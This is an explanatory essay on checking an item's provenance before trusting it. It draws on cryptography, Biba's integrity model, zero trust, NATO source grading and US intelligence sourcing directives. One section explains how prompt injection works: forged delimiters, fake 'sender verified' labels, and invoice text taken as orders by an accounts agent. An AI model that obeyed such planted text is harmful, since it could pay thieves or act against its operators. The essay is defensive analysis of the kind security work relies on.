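# Verifying provenance before extending trust: a security principle for AI systems and its counterpart in intelligence analysis

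## The principle and the distinctions it rests on

The security principle of verifying provenance before extending trust is that a reader, human or machine, should believe a report, obey a message or run a program only after checking where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Several fields share this practice, though no standards body has issued a rule under that name. Intelligence analysts apply it to agents' reports and intercepted messages, and engineers apply it to software and network requests. It now applies more widely because language models that read email and web pages on someone's behalf regularly take in text from strangers.

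Suppose a small firm puts an AI agent (a language model that can call tools, and so act as well as answer) in charge of its accounts inbox. An invoice for €18,400 arrives under the name of a regular supplier, payable to a bank account the firm has never used. A colleague forwards a news report that the same supplier has gone into administration. The IT department sends a link to a free model, hosted on a public site, that would sort scanned receipts. Extending trust can mean obeying an instruction, as in paying the invoice; believing a claim, as in planning around the news report; or running a program, as in installing the model. Some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. The firm can drop a false belief the next day, but it may never recover money sent to a thief, and a hostile program may keep working for months before anyone notices.

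Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what people or programs did to it on the way. The *provenance* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as a chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location and changes of a system or component and its data. Groth and Moreau (2013), in *PROV-Overview*, an introduction to the World Wide Web Consortium's model for exchanging such records, add that the purpose is to help people assess quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Recording and assessment are separate steps. Even a complete history of the invoice (the mail server that sent it, the account that logged in, the program that made the PDF) doesn't show whether to trust it until somebody compares that history with how the supplier normally sends its bills.

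### Five properties that come apart

An item has authenticity if it really comes from the source it names. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since a stated point, such as the moment of sending. Both properties concern the item's history, so a lie can have both. Source reliability is how far a source's record and position justify relying on it in general. Information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true, judged apart from who sent it. Intelligence services grade these two on separate scales. Authority is a source's entitlement to give instructions, which is separate from whether it tells the truth. Any one of these five properties can be present while another is absent.

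| The item has | It lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Integrity | A supplier's real invoice on which an intruder changed the account number in transit |
| Authenticity | Reliability | A genuine post from an account with a long history of hoaxes |
| Authenticity | Credibility | A company's own press release announcing a perpetual-motion machine |
| Authenticity | Authority | A real letter from the supplier telling the agent to raise the firm's payment limit |
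| Integrity | Reliability | An untouched archive copy of a page from a site that invents its stories |
| Integrity | Credibility | A perfect copy of a ledger that was false when the clerk typed it |
| Integrity | Authority | An unaltered purchase order from an employee who left last year |
| Reliability | Credibility | A careful news agency's report of a meeting in Paris, when one participant was on live television in Tokyo |
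| Reliability | Authority | A forecaster with an excellent record who tells the agent to cancel a flight |
| Credibility | Authority | A stranger's email that correctly states a bill is overdue and adds "pay it now" |

Real failures often involve items that would have passed the obvious test. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an August 2025 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, describes several. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after faulty data from its own sensors led its flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly. In 2020 Russian hackers broke into the process by which the company SolarWinds packaged its software, and 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, received malicious code from their real supplier. Nobody noticed for 14 months. Because the hackers altered the software before release, a customer who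 compared the download with the released version would have found no difference, so a claim of integrity has to specify its starting point. In the voice-clone scams of 2024, by contrast, the source itself was fake, and relatives heard a convincing voice that belonged to no one in the family.

Schneier and Ottenheimer class all of these as failures of integrity. Their April 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, uses the word broadly to cover accuracy, completeness, quality and a trustworthy source. But an engineer can establish that no bit of a sensor reading changed between the sensor and the computer without learning whether the sensor worked. If "integrity" covers both, somebody may mistake assurance that the data is unchanged for assurance that it is accurate, so the narrow sense of unchanged data is safer for reasoning about checks.

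### The argument and what would break it

Set out as an argument, the principle has four premises.

1. Content alone does not reliably show whether an item is honest, unaltered or entitled to instruct.
2. People and machines can record origin and handling in ways that make forgery hard.
3. Origin and handling predict honesty and safety well enough to act on.
4. The reasoner will act on the record once it has it.

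Therefore trust should follow the check.

Premise 1 would be false if a careful reader could tell forged items from genuine ones by their wording, sound or look, with an error rate the reader could accept. Premise 2 would be false if forging the record were little harder for an attacker than forging the item. Premise 3 would be false if established sources with clean records passed on falsehoods and harmful code about as often as strangers do. Premise 4 is false of any reasoner that learns a document has no known origin and then treats it exactly like one with a sound history.

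The conclusion also needs an assumption about cost, which the premises leave out. Let *p* be the chance that an item is bad, *L* the loss from trusting a bad one, *d* the share of bad items the check catches, *c* the cost of checking, *f* the share of good items the check wrongly turns away, and *B* what a good item is worth. The check pays when

*p · d · L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f · B*.

To use invented figures for the invoice, if one in 200 requests to use a new account is fraudulent and a call to the supplier's known number catches nine frauds in ten, the call saves an average of 0.005 × 0.9 × €18,400, or about €83, and takes a few minutes. For a news item that the agent will only mention in a weekly digest, *L* is near zero, and the same effort may be wasted. If the reasoner ignores the result of the check, *d* is zero, however good the records are.

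In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Barath Raghavan and Schneier argue that designers can give an agent only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. Verifying every input takes time, and the faster an agent acts, the less time it has to verify.

### What a hash, a signature and a certificate prove

Premise 2 relies on cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a quite different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. So if a publisher posts the hash of a model, and the agent computes the same hash from its own copy, the agent has the file that the publisher hashed. The match establishes integrity, meaning that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed.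 It doesn't establish authenticity, because an attacker who replaces the file on the download page can also replace the hash printed beside it.

A digital signature ties the file to a key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one public and one private, and creates the signature by combining the file's hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed or the keys don't match. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes, but it doesn't identify that person, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and attach the supplier's name to it.

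A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named web domain, company or person. The reader's software has a list of authorities it accepts, so a certificate proves only that one of them vouched for this link.

All these checks can pass and the firm can still lose its money. A thief who steals the supplier's private key can sign as the supplier, and a thief who registers a domain one letter away from the supplier's can get a valid certificate for the misspelt name. Even a genuine signature from the real supplier doesn't prove that anyone delivered the goods. Schneier and Ottenheimer, in the August essay in Schneier on Security, liken signatures to a title deed that proves ownership, but the comparison overstates what a signature proves. A signature covers one act of approval, so tracing an item through five pairs of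 hands takes a signed entry from each, plus protection for the log. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04* reproduces a NIST control under which organisations should likewise consider procedures against unauthorised changes to provenance records. Signed manifests for documents and models build on these parts.

### Why a language model reads orders and data as one text

Premise 4 is easy to grant for a conscientious clerk but much more doubtful for a language model, because of how the model takes in text. Software first splits all input into tokens, short chunks of characters, and gives each a number. The operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the invoice, the web page and the output of every tool then go into one long sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. A well-written database program, by contrast,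 passes a customer's name to the database through a slot reserved for data, so the database stores it as a name even if it happens to spell out a command.

The model has no such slot. Developers insert markers to show where a user's turn begins or a document ends, and they can strip the reserved markers from outside text. But the model has only a trained tendency to follow these markers, and nothing in its architecture enforces them.

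In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "prompt injection" to attacks that exploit this by placing text in material the model will read, which the model then treats as an instruction. In Schneier on Security, Raghavan and Schneier argue that the weakness is architectural, since "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". They find flaws in each of the usual defences. Attackers can copy delimiters or claim a higher place in a hierarchy of instructions, and a second model guarding the first gives them another target. If the agent summarises its history to remove an injection, the summary may preserve it. Raghavan and Schneier say only that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in today's models, and some defences try to enforce the boundary from outside the model.

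Suppose the mail software checks an invoice's sender and adds "sender verified" above the invoice before the model reads it. The model receives that label as more text in the same sequence, and a thief can type the same two words at the top of a forged invoice. A designer who wants the provenance record to constrain the agent therefore has to keep a copy in ordinary software around the model, where text in an invoice cannot change it.

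### Older roots

Courts and archives worked on verifying provenance long before computer scientists did. Police keep a chain of custody, a log of everyone who held a piece of evidence between its seizure and the trial, so that a court can tell who had the chance to swap it or tamper with it. Librarians and archivists want similar facts for other reasons. DCMI's *Provenance*, a field in the Dublin Core vocabulary for describing documents, records changes of ownership and custody that matter for a resource's authenticity, integrity and interpretation. Archivists also keep records of different origins apart to preserve their context, a rule set out in InterPARES Trust's glossary entry *provenance*. A language model does roughly the opposite when it reads two documents as one sequence. A custody log starts only when the first custodian receives the item, so a letter forged before then can still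 have a flawless log.

This question arose in computer security in the 1970s. Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for a US Air Force project when the military had concentrated on who could read classified information and much less on who could change it. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs may read it, but hardly anyone should be able to alter it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. An enemy might write to the database directly, or might prepare data or a procedure that a trusted program later uses. Biba compares the direct attack to an assault with a knife and the indirect one to poison in food. Guarding against the indirect attack requires knowing the information's provenance at each access, or in Biba's words, "both the ultimate source and transfer path of the accessed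 information".

Biba gives each running program *s* and each file *o* an integrity level, written il(*s*) and il(*o*), from an ordered set. His strict policy has two main rules:

- *s* may read *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*);
- *s* may modify *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*).

A program may read only files at least as trusted as itself and write only to files no more trusted than itself. Because these rules hold at every step, information that passes through any series of programs and files cannot end up in a file more trusted than the one it started in. The drawback is that a trusted program cannot read much of the information that might be useful to it.

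Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read less trusted data, but then lowers the program's integrity level, il(*s*), to that of the data, il(*o*). Under this policy, the accounts agent would lose the right to modify the payment ledger after reading a stranger's web page. Biba found this behaviour disagreeable in practice, because a program can lose the access it needs to do its work and regain it only by restarting. His looser ring policy lets a program read anything and makes the program responsible for validating what it read. An agent that browses the open web and decides what to act on has the same responsibility, and it has to do the validating in the same sequence of text that carries the attack.

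In the MITRE report, a system has integrity if it keeps to a defined code of behaviour, and some outside body decides beforehand whether that code is any good. A model that its maker trained badly and then guarded well would therefore have integrity. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's work, adds that a program can leak a secret only if it has read it, but can introduce bad information without having read any. Vetting every input therefore doesn't remove the need to place some trust in the program itself.

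Zero trust applies the same suspicion to networks. Firms used to guard the edge of the network and give anyone inside broad access, so an intruder who got through could move about freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST guide also known as SP 800-207, assumes that the intruder is already inside. A decision point evaluates each request based on the requester's identity, the state of the device and the firm's policy, and an enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection. Access to one resource does not grant access to another. The guide separates authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether they may have what they asked for. This distinction is much like the one between authenticity and authority. Rose and colleagues compare the trusted zone to the gate area of an airport, where everyone who has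 passed the security checkpoint is trusted. They would shrink that zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever needs protecting.

The scheme's tenets do not apply to anonymous public business, since an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on strangers. An AI agent that reads the web does much of its work outside that scope. It can decline to follow instructions on a page, but it cannot ask the author of every page for credentials.

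### Data integrity as the basis for trusting agents

In an August 2025 essay in Schneier on Security, Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that once AI agents move money and operate infrastructure, trust in them has to rest on integrity ahead of intelligence or efficiency. An autonomous system may miss a lapse that people sometimes catch, and make the damage much worse. Schneier and Ottenheimer call for integrity in a system's inputs, processing, storage and transmission, and in whether information flows as the norms of its setting allow. For inputs, they recommend authenticating sources, signing sensor data and cross-checking across diverse channels. Cross-checking matters because data from the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX would have passed both authentication and signature checks.

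Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, applies this argument by proposing that people's data be kept in a store they control, separate from the AI system, so that they can see and correct what the system uses. In 2026, SC Media reported his stricter view that a system nobody can guarantee against compromise "can't be trusted". Hardly any agent would meet that standard, and most accounts clerks would also fail it. The inequality above suggests that it is more useful to ask how much a given check lowers the expected loss from a given action.

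Schneier's two co-written essays on agents reach different conclusions about integrity. In August, he and Ottenheimer wrote that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist and that people need to change their mind-set. In October, in Schneier on Security, he and Raghavan doubted whether the architecture of today's agents permits integrity at all, and asked how anyone could sign semantics. Both can be right, because hashes and signatures protect an invoice, a news report or a model file only up to the moment of use. A signature can't guarantee that the agent won't treat a line in the invoice as an order, or that it will keep the report's meaning when it summarises it.

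## Reliability and credibility: how intelligence services grade sources and reports

Even if the news that the firm's supplier has gone into administration came unaltered from a trade newsletter, the accounts agent still doesn't know whether to believe it. Intelligence officers have the same problem, and many of them record their judgment as a letter for the source and a number for the report.

Officers call this scheme the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed it during the Second World War, and Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited its director, John Godfrey. Admiralty orders forbade staff to discuss the nature of a source on paper and required them to raise any doubts in person with a few senior officers. A short grade suited this secrecy because a reader could learn from it how far to trust a source without learning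 who or what the source was. NATO members and the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) still use the system. Military doctrine prescribes it for human intelligence, the information that officers gather from people, according to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), which proposes a formal logic for the same task.

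### The two scales

The definitions below follow STANAG 2511, NATO's January 2003 agreement on intelligence reports, as Dragos reproduced it in a working group's online forum. NATO has since revised the wording (a 1 now means "completely credible") but kept the structure.

| Letter | Source reliability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted; the service can depend on it with confidence |
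| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt left in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally; deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used before and unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |

| Number | Information credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
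| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
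| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing known about the target offers a comparison |

The agreement requires officers to consider reliability and credibility independently. A B2 report comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. An E1 report comes from a source that has proved unreliable, but a separate source has confirmed it. An F6 report comes from a source the service has never used, and the service has no information to check it against.

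F and 6 mean that the source or report cannot be judged, though their position at the bottom of the scales makes them easy to mistake for the worst grades. The US Army's manual for human intelligence collectors states that a source graded F may or may not be reliable. A first message would probably get F6 whether it came from a well-placed defector or a crank. Software that ranked F below E, or discarded everything graded worse than D, would throw away every new source the service acquired. Officers can also misuse these grades to avoid a difficult judgment, and the NATO text allows a 6 only when no other rating would be accurate.

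The letter also merges several kinds of doubt, since in the Army's manual it covers a source's authenticity, trustworthiness and competency. A source might get a B because he could be an impostor, could be lying, or doesn't understand the missile he is describing, and a reader who sees only the B cannot tell which. US intelligence products address this with source descriptors, which are short notes on what affects a source's quality.

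### How people use the grades

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an early test of the rule that graders should rate the source and the report independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the ratings on short field reports in a US Army exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. In 87% of the ratings, the letter and number matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on to F6), and 74% of all ratings were B2. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' answer about one time in seven when rating the source and about half the time when rating the report. A flow diagram of simple questions did not help them.

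Matching grades alone don't prove that officers broke the rule. Good sources send true reports more often than bad ones do, so letters and numbers would tend to match even if two officers assigned them separately. But that tendency doesn't easily explain why one combination out of 36 made up three-quarters of all ratings, which looks more like officers choosing it by default.

Samet's own subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, who did the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. In one exercise they saw a report's letter and estimated how likely each number was, then did the reverse. Ten captains gave each of the six numbers the same chance, whatever the letter. The other 27 expected an A to go with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on. Samet counts the ten as following the Army's field manual, but their answers imply that a completely reliable source is as likely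 to send an improbable report as a probable one. The manual's rule that the two ratings be judged independently makes more sense as an instruction not to simply copy the letter into the number. Officers could follow that instruction and still produce ratings that are correlated across many reports. Even this version of the rule is hard to follow, and 24 of the 37 said that they could not truly make the two judgments independently. Samet points out that an officer who knows nothing else about a report can estimate its accuracy only from the source's reliability.

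The captains also compared pairs of reports with conflicting grades, such as an A3 report predicting an attack on camp X and a C1 report predicting an attack on camp Y, and picked the likelier attack. Across 100 such pairs, they chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. When they assigned probabilities to single reports, a C1 averaged 0.87, a B2 0.81 and an A3 0.74. Two steps down the letter scale lowered the probability about as much as one step down the number scale. The captains mostly agreed on the order of the grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between any two of them, but they agreed much less on the probability each grade implied. "Fairly reliable" meant a 40% chance of truth to one captain and 80% to another, and "possibly true" had the same spread.

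Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, blame the scales as well as the people who use them, and argue that such methods mask analysts' subjectivity when they should guide it. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies probability theory to human intelligence, reports their criticisms in more detail. Phrases such as "usually reliable" have no fixed meaning. The NATO standard does not distinguish eyewitnesses from people repeating hearsay, or take into account whether a source is competent to judge what he reports. A source's reliability can also change sharply with the subject and the circumstances, but the code gives it a single letter. Irwin and Mandel suggest that officers favour B2 because it is safe for them. It signals that the report has value without making the officer seem overconfident or uncritical. That would explain the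 many B2s in the 1968 exercise, though the exercise did not test motives. Irwin and Mandel would replace the all-purpose scale with flexible guidelines suited to the context.

*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grades with no report attached, including A1, A5, E1 and E5, the four combinations of the best and worst letters and numbers. For each grade, participants rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

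Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings. When the two conflicted, their relative influence depended on whether people were rating trustworthiness or accuracy. On trustworthiness, the analysts favoured the report with the better source in all three pairs that Kelly and colleagues compared, and the non-experts did so in two. On accuracy, the analysts rated E1 above A5, but otherwise neither group clearly favoured the letter or the number. The word "trustworthy" apparently draws attention to the source even when the question is about the information. The distinction matters because only the accuracy ratings consistently predicted whether people said they would use a report. These results differ from Samet's, in which the number dominated. Some of the difference may be because Samet asked whether an attack would happen, while Kelly and colleagues asked about information in the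 abstract.

Kelly and colleagues asked several questions twice to see whether people gave the same answer. An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues (2023) had found analysts more consistent when the letter and number agreed, as in A1, than when they clashed, as in A5. However, its error measure tended to give smaller errors for ratings near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. Kelly and colleagues used a measure that mildly penalises extreme ratings and found that answers were most consistent for moderately mismatched grades such as A3. Analysts were least consistent for matching grades, while among non-experts the difference between moderate mismatches and full matches could be due to chance. Because the finding depends on the choice of measure, it's hard to rely much on either result, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence for the earlier hypothesis inconclusive.

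Neither Samet nor Kelly and colleagues compared grades with what later proved true. Samet told the captains to assume the grades were correct. These experiments show how people interpret grades, but not whether a source's record predicts the truth of its next report, as the third premise of the principle requires.

### From a grade to a probability

A reader who wants to act on a report needs one figure, the chance that it is true. The standard way to get it uses odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a report changes the odds like this:

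*odds after the report = odds before × P(report | event) ÷ P(report | no event)*

P(report | event) is the chance that the source would send this report if the event were real, and P(report | no event) is the chance that the source would send it if the event were not real. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second.

Suppose the supplier has been paying its own bills late, and the agent puts the chance that it has gone into administration at 0.2. Suppose the newsletter reports such an event 80% of the time when it has happened and 10% of the time when it has not. (All these figures are invented.) The odds before the report are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. The odds after the report are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67.

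Now suppose the story comes from an account that posts rumours of collapse about half of all firms, whether or not they are in trouble. Every post carries a valid signature, so the agent can be certain who sent it. But the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, so the probability stays at 0.2 and the agent learns nothing new about the supplier.

Authentication does help when the source is informative. If the agent can't verify that the story came from the newsletter, it has to allow for a forger. Suppose the chance of a forger is 30%, and a forger would send the story regardless of the facts. The report would then arrive 86% of the time if the event were real (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3) and 37% of the time if it were not (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3). The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.3, and the probability of the event after the report is about 0.37 instead of 0.67. A signature check that ruled out a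 forger would restore the ratio to 8, but it couldn't raise the ratio above the limit set by the newsletter's reliability.

*From Unreliable Sources* uses this arithmetic to criticise the Admiralty Code. It matches source reliability to the likelihood of the report, and information credibility to the probability of the event before the report came in. The code lists the two grades side by side without combining them, so a reader cannot tell whether a B3 or a C2 report is more likely to be true. The essay attributes intelligence failures to leaving out one or the other. Analysts accepted trusted sources' reports of mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, which came chiefly from the informant codenamed Curveball, without asking how plausible they were. In 1973 human sources warned Israeli intelligence of Egypt's plan to attack, but it held to its prior view that no attack was coming.

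The number is also an awkward substitute for a prior probability. Grades 3 to 5 depend on how well a report fits what the service already knew, but a 1 depends on confirmation by another source, which is new evidence. An analyst who uses a 1 as the prior and then updates on the confirming report counts that report twice.

The letter does not supply a likelihood ratio either. The NATO definitions refer to a source's past success, which suggests counting how many of its reports proved true, but that count depends on the subject as well as the source. The newsletter in the example is correct about two-thirds of the time when a fifth of the firms it covers are failing. If only 2% were failing, the same habits would make it correct about 14% of the time, and an officer might lower its grade from B or C to D. *From Unreliable Sources* describes how an adversary can also exploit the count by feeding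 a service many true but trivial facts through one channel, and then a single harmful lie.

Samet recommended replacing the pair of grades with one numerical probability for each report, while keeping a separate running record of each source. Kelly and colleagues mention a proposal by Icard in which officers choose among nine described categories, each combining a source rated honest, imprecise or dishonest with content rated true, indeterminate or false. A single number is easier to act on but hard to correct. If the newsletter's editor turns out to have been paid for the story, a reader who kept only the 0.67 cannot remove the newsletter's contribution, while one who also kept the prior and the likelihood ratio can return to 0.2 and start again.

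### Is this the genetic fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when only its merits matter. A system for grading sources can look like an official version of this mistake. If a hoaxer reports that a supplier has gone into administration, the report may still be true, because its truth depends on the supplier's affairs.

The charge fails when the reader has only the report. The agent hasn't seen the supplier's accounts. It knows only that a certain source sent a certain sentence, and how much it can learn from that depends on how often the source sends such sentences when they are false. The report's origin is therefore part of the evidence. A reader who ignores it must still give the report some weight, and will end up giving the newsletter and the rumour account the same amount. *Credibility Models* describes software for combining intelligence on terrorism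 that takes origin into account. The software includes hypotheses about the objectivity, competence and veracity, among other factors, of human sources, websites and news outlets, and a successful attack on a source's character can undermine what that source has reported. The same attack would be irrelevant to an argument that readers could check for themselves.

*From Unreliable Sources* goes further and treats a report's genealogy, the chain of people it passed through, as the best basis for judging reliability. It defines reliability as the share of the original information that reaches the end of the chain, calculated by multiplying the shares preserved at each link. If the first witness preserves 0.5 of the information and a second person passes on 0.9 of that, 0.45 remains, so a careful last link cannot make up for a poor first one. This figure is not the probability that the report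 is true.

The objection is right when the reader can examine the merits directly. Once the agent has found the supplier in the public insolvency register, the newsletter's track record hardly matters. Similarly, a reader who can check a mathematical proof line by line doesn't need to consider who wrote it.

A bad source does not make a claim false. The rumour account's story left the probability at 0.2, and a reader who lowered it to zero because of the account's reputation would be committing the fallacy. A report counts against a claim only if the source is more likely to send it when the claim is false. If the newsletter's figures were reversed, so that it reported 10% of real failures and 80% of imaginary ones, its story would lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.03. Under the Admiralty Code, that newsletter and a source that reports at random might both get an E, though the newsletter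 would be far more informative. The code does guard against dismissing a report solely because of its source, since it allows the grade E1. Samet's captains put the probability that a report was true at 0.18 when it was graded E with no number, and at about 0.75 when it was graded E1.

The two accounts disagree about whether a source's reports should change its reliability grade. *Credibility Models* treats every report as also being evidence about the source that sent it. *From Unreliable Sources* calls it a fallacy to revise a source's reliability because other sources agree or disagree with it, and warns that an adversary can create many sources that vouch for one another. That risk is a good reason to distrust agreement among sources that may share an origin, but not to ignore a comparison with the insolvency register, since nobody could assign the reliability letter without comparisons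 of that kind.

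## Traceability: what an intelligence product must say about its sources

Traceability means that a reader can work back from a statement to the sources behind it. Suppose the newsletter's editor did take money for the story about the supplier. The firm now has to find every conclusion that relied on the story, from the cash forecast to the letter cancelling an order. That takes minutes if each conclusion cites its sources, but it may be impossible if somebody blended the story into a general summary of the supplier's finances.

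The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets traceability rules in Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203 covers analysis in general, ICD 206 covers sourcing and ICD 505 covers AI. A more detailed standard, ICS 206-01, applies the sourcing rules to public and commercial data.

### Separating information from judgment

ODNI's current *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) lists nine tradecraft standards. Under the first, analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and use source descriptors to describe anything that affects the quality of those sources. This includes a source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and possible deception.

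The third standard requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. In the accounts example, the newsletter's statement that a company has gone into administration is information. The agent assumes that the company is the firm's supplier and not a sister business with nearly the same name. It judges that next month's delivery won't arrive. If the assumption is wrong, the judgment loses its support even though the newsletter was accurate. ICD 203 therefore requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information, and to explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption were wrong.

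ICD 203 also defines words for probability. "Likely" and "probable" both mean 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95%, and five other bands cover the rest of the range from 1% to 99%. Analysts may also state a confidence level, which reflects how good the basis for a judgment is, but they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. The bands apply to events, and the directive has no equivalent scale for sources. Two analysts can therefore still mean different things when they write that a source has "good access", just as Samet's captains disagreed widely about how likely a "fairly reliable" source was to be right.

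### How a judgment gets its citation

ICD 206 sets out the detailed sourcing requirements for intelligence products. The Federation of American Scientists' public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, dates the current version to 22 January 2015. The directive applies to types of product that each agency designates, mainly assessments that rely on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information.

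ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source directly, or where a specific judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on one. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not merely to show how much they read. A long bibliography would make it harder to see which few documents the conclusion depends on.

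Next, the analyst should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. For the supplier's insolvency, that would be the entry in the public register rather than the newsletter's account of it. If the original is, say, a raw recording and the analyst relied on a translated transcript, the analyst can cite the transcript.

The endnote must identify the source well enough for a reader to find it. Under the directive, a source descriptor should preferably appear in the main text, and if it doesn't, the endnote must include one. Analysts may write their own descriptors for public information, but for intelligence and diplomatic reports they must take the descriptor from the source document, and must note and explain any substantial change. This keeps a warning such as "the source has a grudge against the minister" from being lost as the report passes from one writer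 to the next.

Here is a fictional finding about an invented country, with "(U)" marking unclassified text:

> (U) Norland will probably station submarines at Port Calder before the end of 2027. In March 2026 the port authority invited bids to deepen the northern channel to 14 metres, 5 metres more than the port's current ships need.¹ This judgment depends on the assumption that the authority does not expect larger cargo ships. If it does, the dredging is weak evidence that submarines will be based there.

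> ¹ (U) Port Calder Authority; tender PCA-2026-0317; "Deepening of the Northern Channel"; posted 17 March 2026; page 4; information extracted: (U); whole document: (U). *Source descriptor:* Official procurement notice. The authority has direct knowledge of the planned works but does not state their purpose, and it cancelled two earlier tenders before work began.

> *Source summary statement:* (U) The judgment depends mainly on one official document. Commercial satellite images show new fencing around the northern pier, which would suit a naval base or a customs area. No source reports an order to move submarines.

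The finding gives the judgment first, in which "probably" means 55–80%, then the information and the assumption. The endnote has all the elements that ICD 206 requires: its own classification, the originator, an unambiguous identifier, the title, the date, the page, the classifications of the extract and of the document, and the descriptor. If the authority withdraws the tender, an analyst can search for PCA-2026-0317 and find every product that cites the tender.

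The directive strongly encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement. The statement should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which sources matter most to the main judgments, and where they support or contradict one another. In the Norland example, it may be the most useful part of the sourcing, because a reader who saw only the endnote would know that the tender was real and official but could miss that nothing else points specifically to submarines.

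The descriptor helps a reader estimate the likelihood ratio needed to update a probability, though it doesn't supply the ratio itself. Since the authority never states the purpose of its works, the reader has to ask how often ports deepen channels for ordinary commercial reasons, and may conclude that the tender deserves much less weight than its official origin suggests.

### Sources that vanish and products that cannot wait

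A web page can change after an analyst cites it. ICD 206 therefore requires the agency to keep a record of any source that is dynamic, short-lived or outside its normal storage for at least one year. If a product states how long its judgments will remain valid, as National Intelligence Estimates do, the agency must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. ODNI's examples of sources that need saving include the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 that presumably meant a chat between people, but the rule fits a conversation with a language model equally well, since repeating the question may produce a different answer.

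One year is short for a judgment that people may cite for a decade. After that, the endnote may identify a page that no longer exists, leaving later readers with only the analyst's description of the evidence.

In a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, an agency may send out a product before its sourcing is complete. It must then reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most. This exception is sensible because the delay from checking can outweigh the benefit: a warning of an attack tomorrow is worth little next week. But a commander may act on the first version and never open the second, so the reissued product is much more useful for reviewing a decision afterwards than for preventing a bad one.

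Traceability also depends on who is reading. Agencies remove sourcing from products they release to the public, so the public can't check the judgments in them. Agencies may also omit parts of an endnote that would raise the classification of the surrounding text, as long as an authorised reader can still find the source.

### Citing AI tools and data brokers

ICS 206-01 adapts these rules to open sources. ODNI first issued it in 2017 without making it public and signed a new, unclassified version on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that the new version covers public and commercial data services, as well as AI systems that classify material or generate text, and that it calls on agencies to limit sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

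The standard separates publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from the other two to answer an intelligence question. In a guide for practitioners, Pangea Research distinguishes the first two by whether a reader can check the source. Anyone can look up a public court filing, but a commercial database may require a subscription. The definitions that Pangea Research quotes are less clear-cut, since "publicly available" includes information that the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A citation that states the actual obstacle, such as a paywall, is more useful than one that gives only the category.

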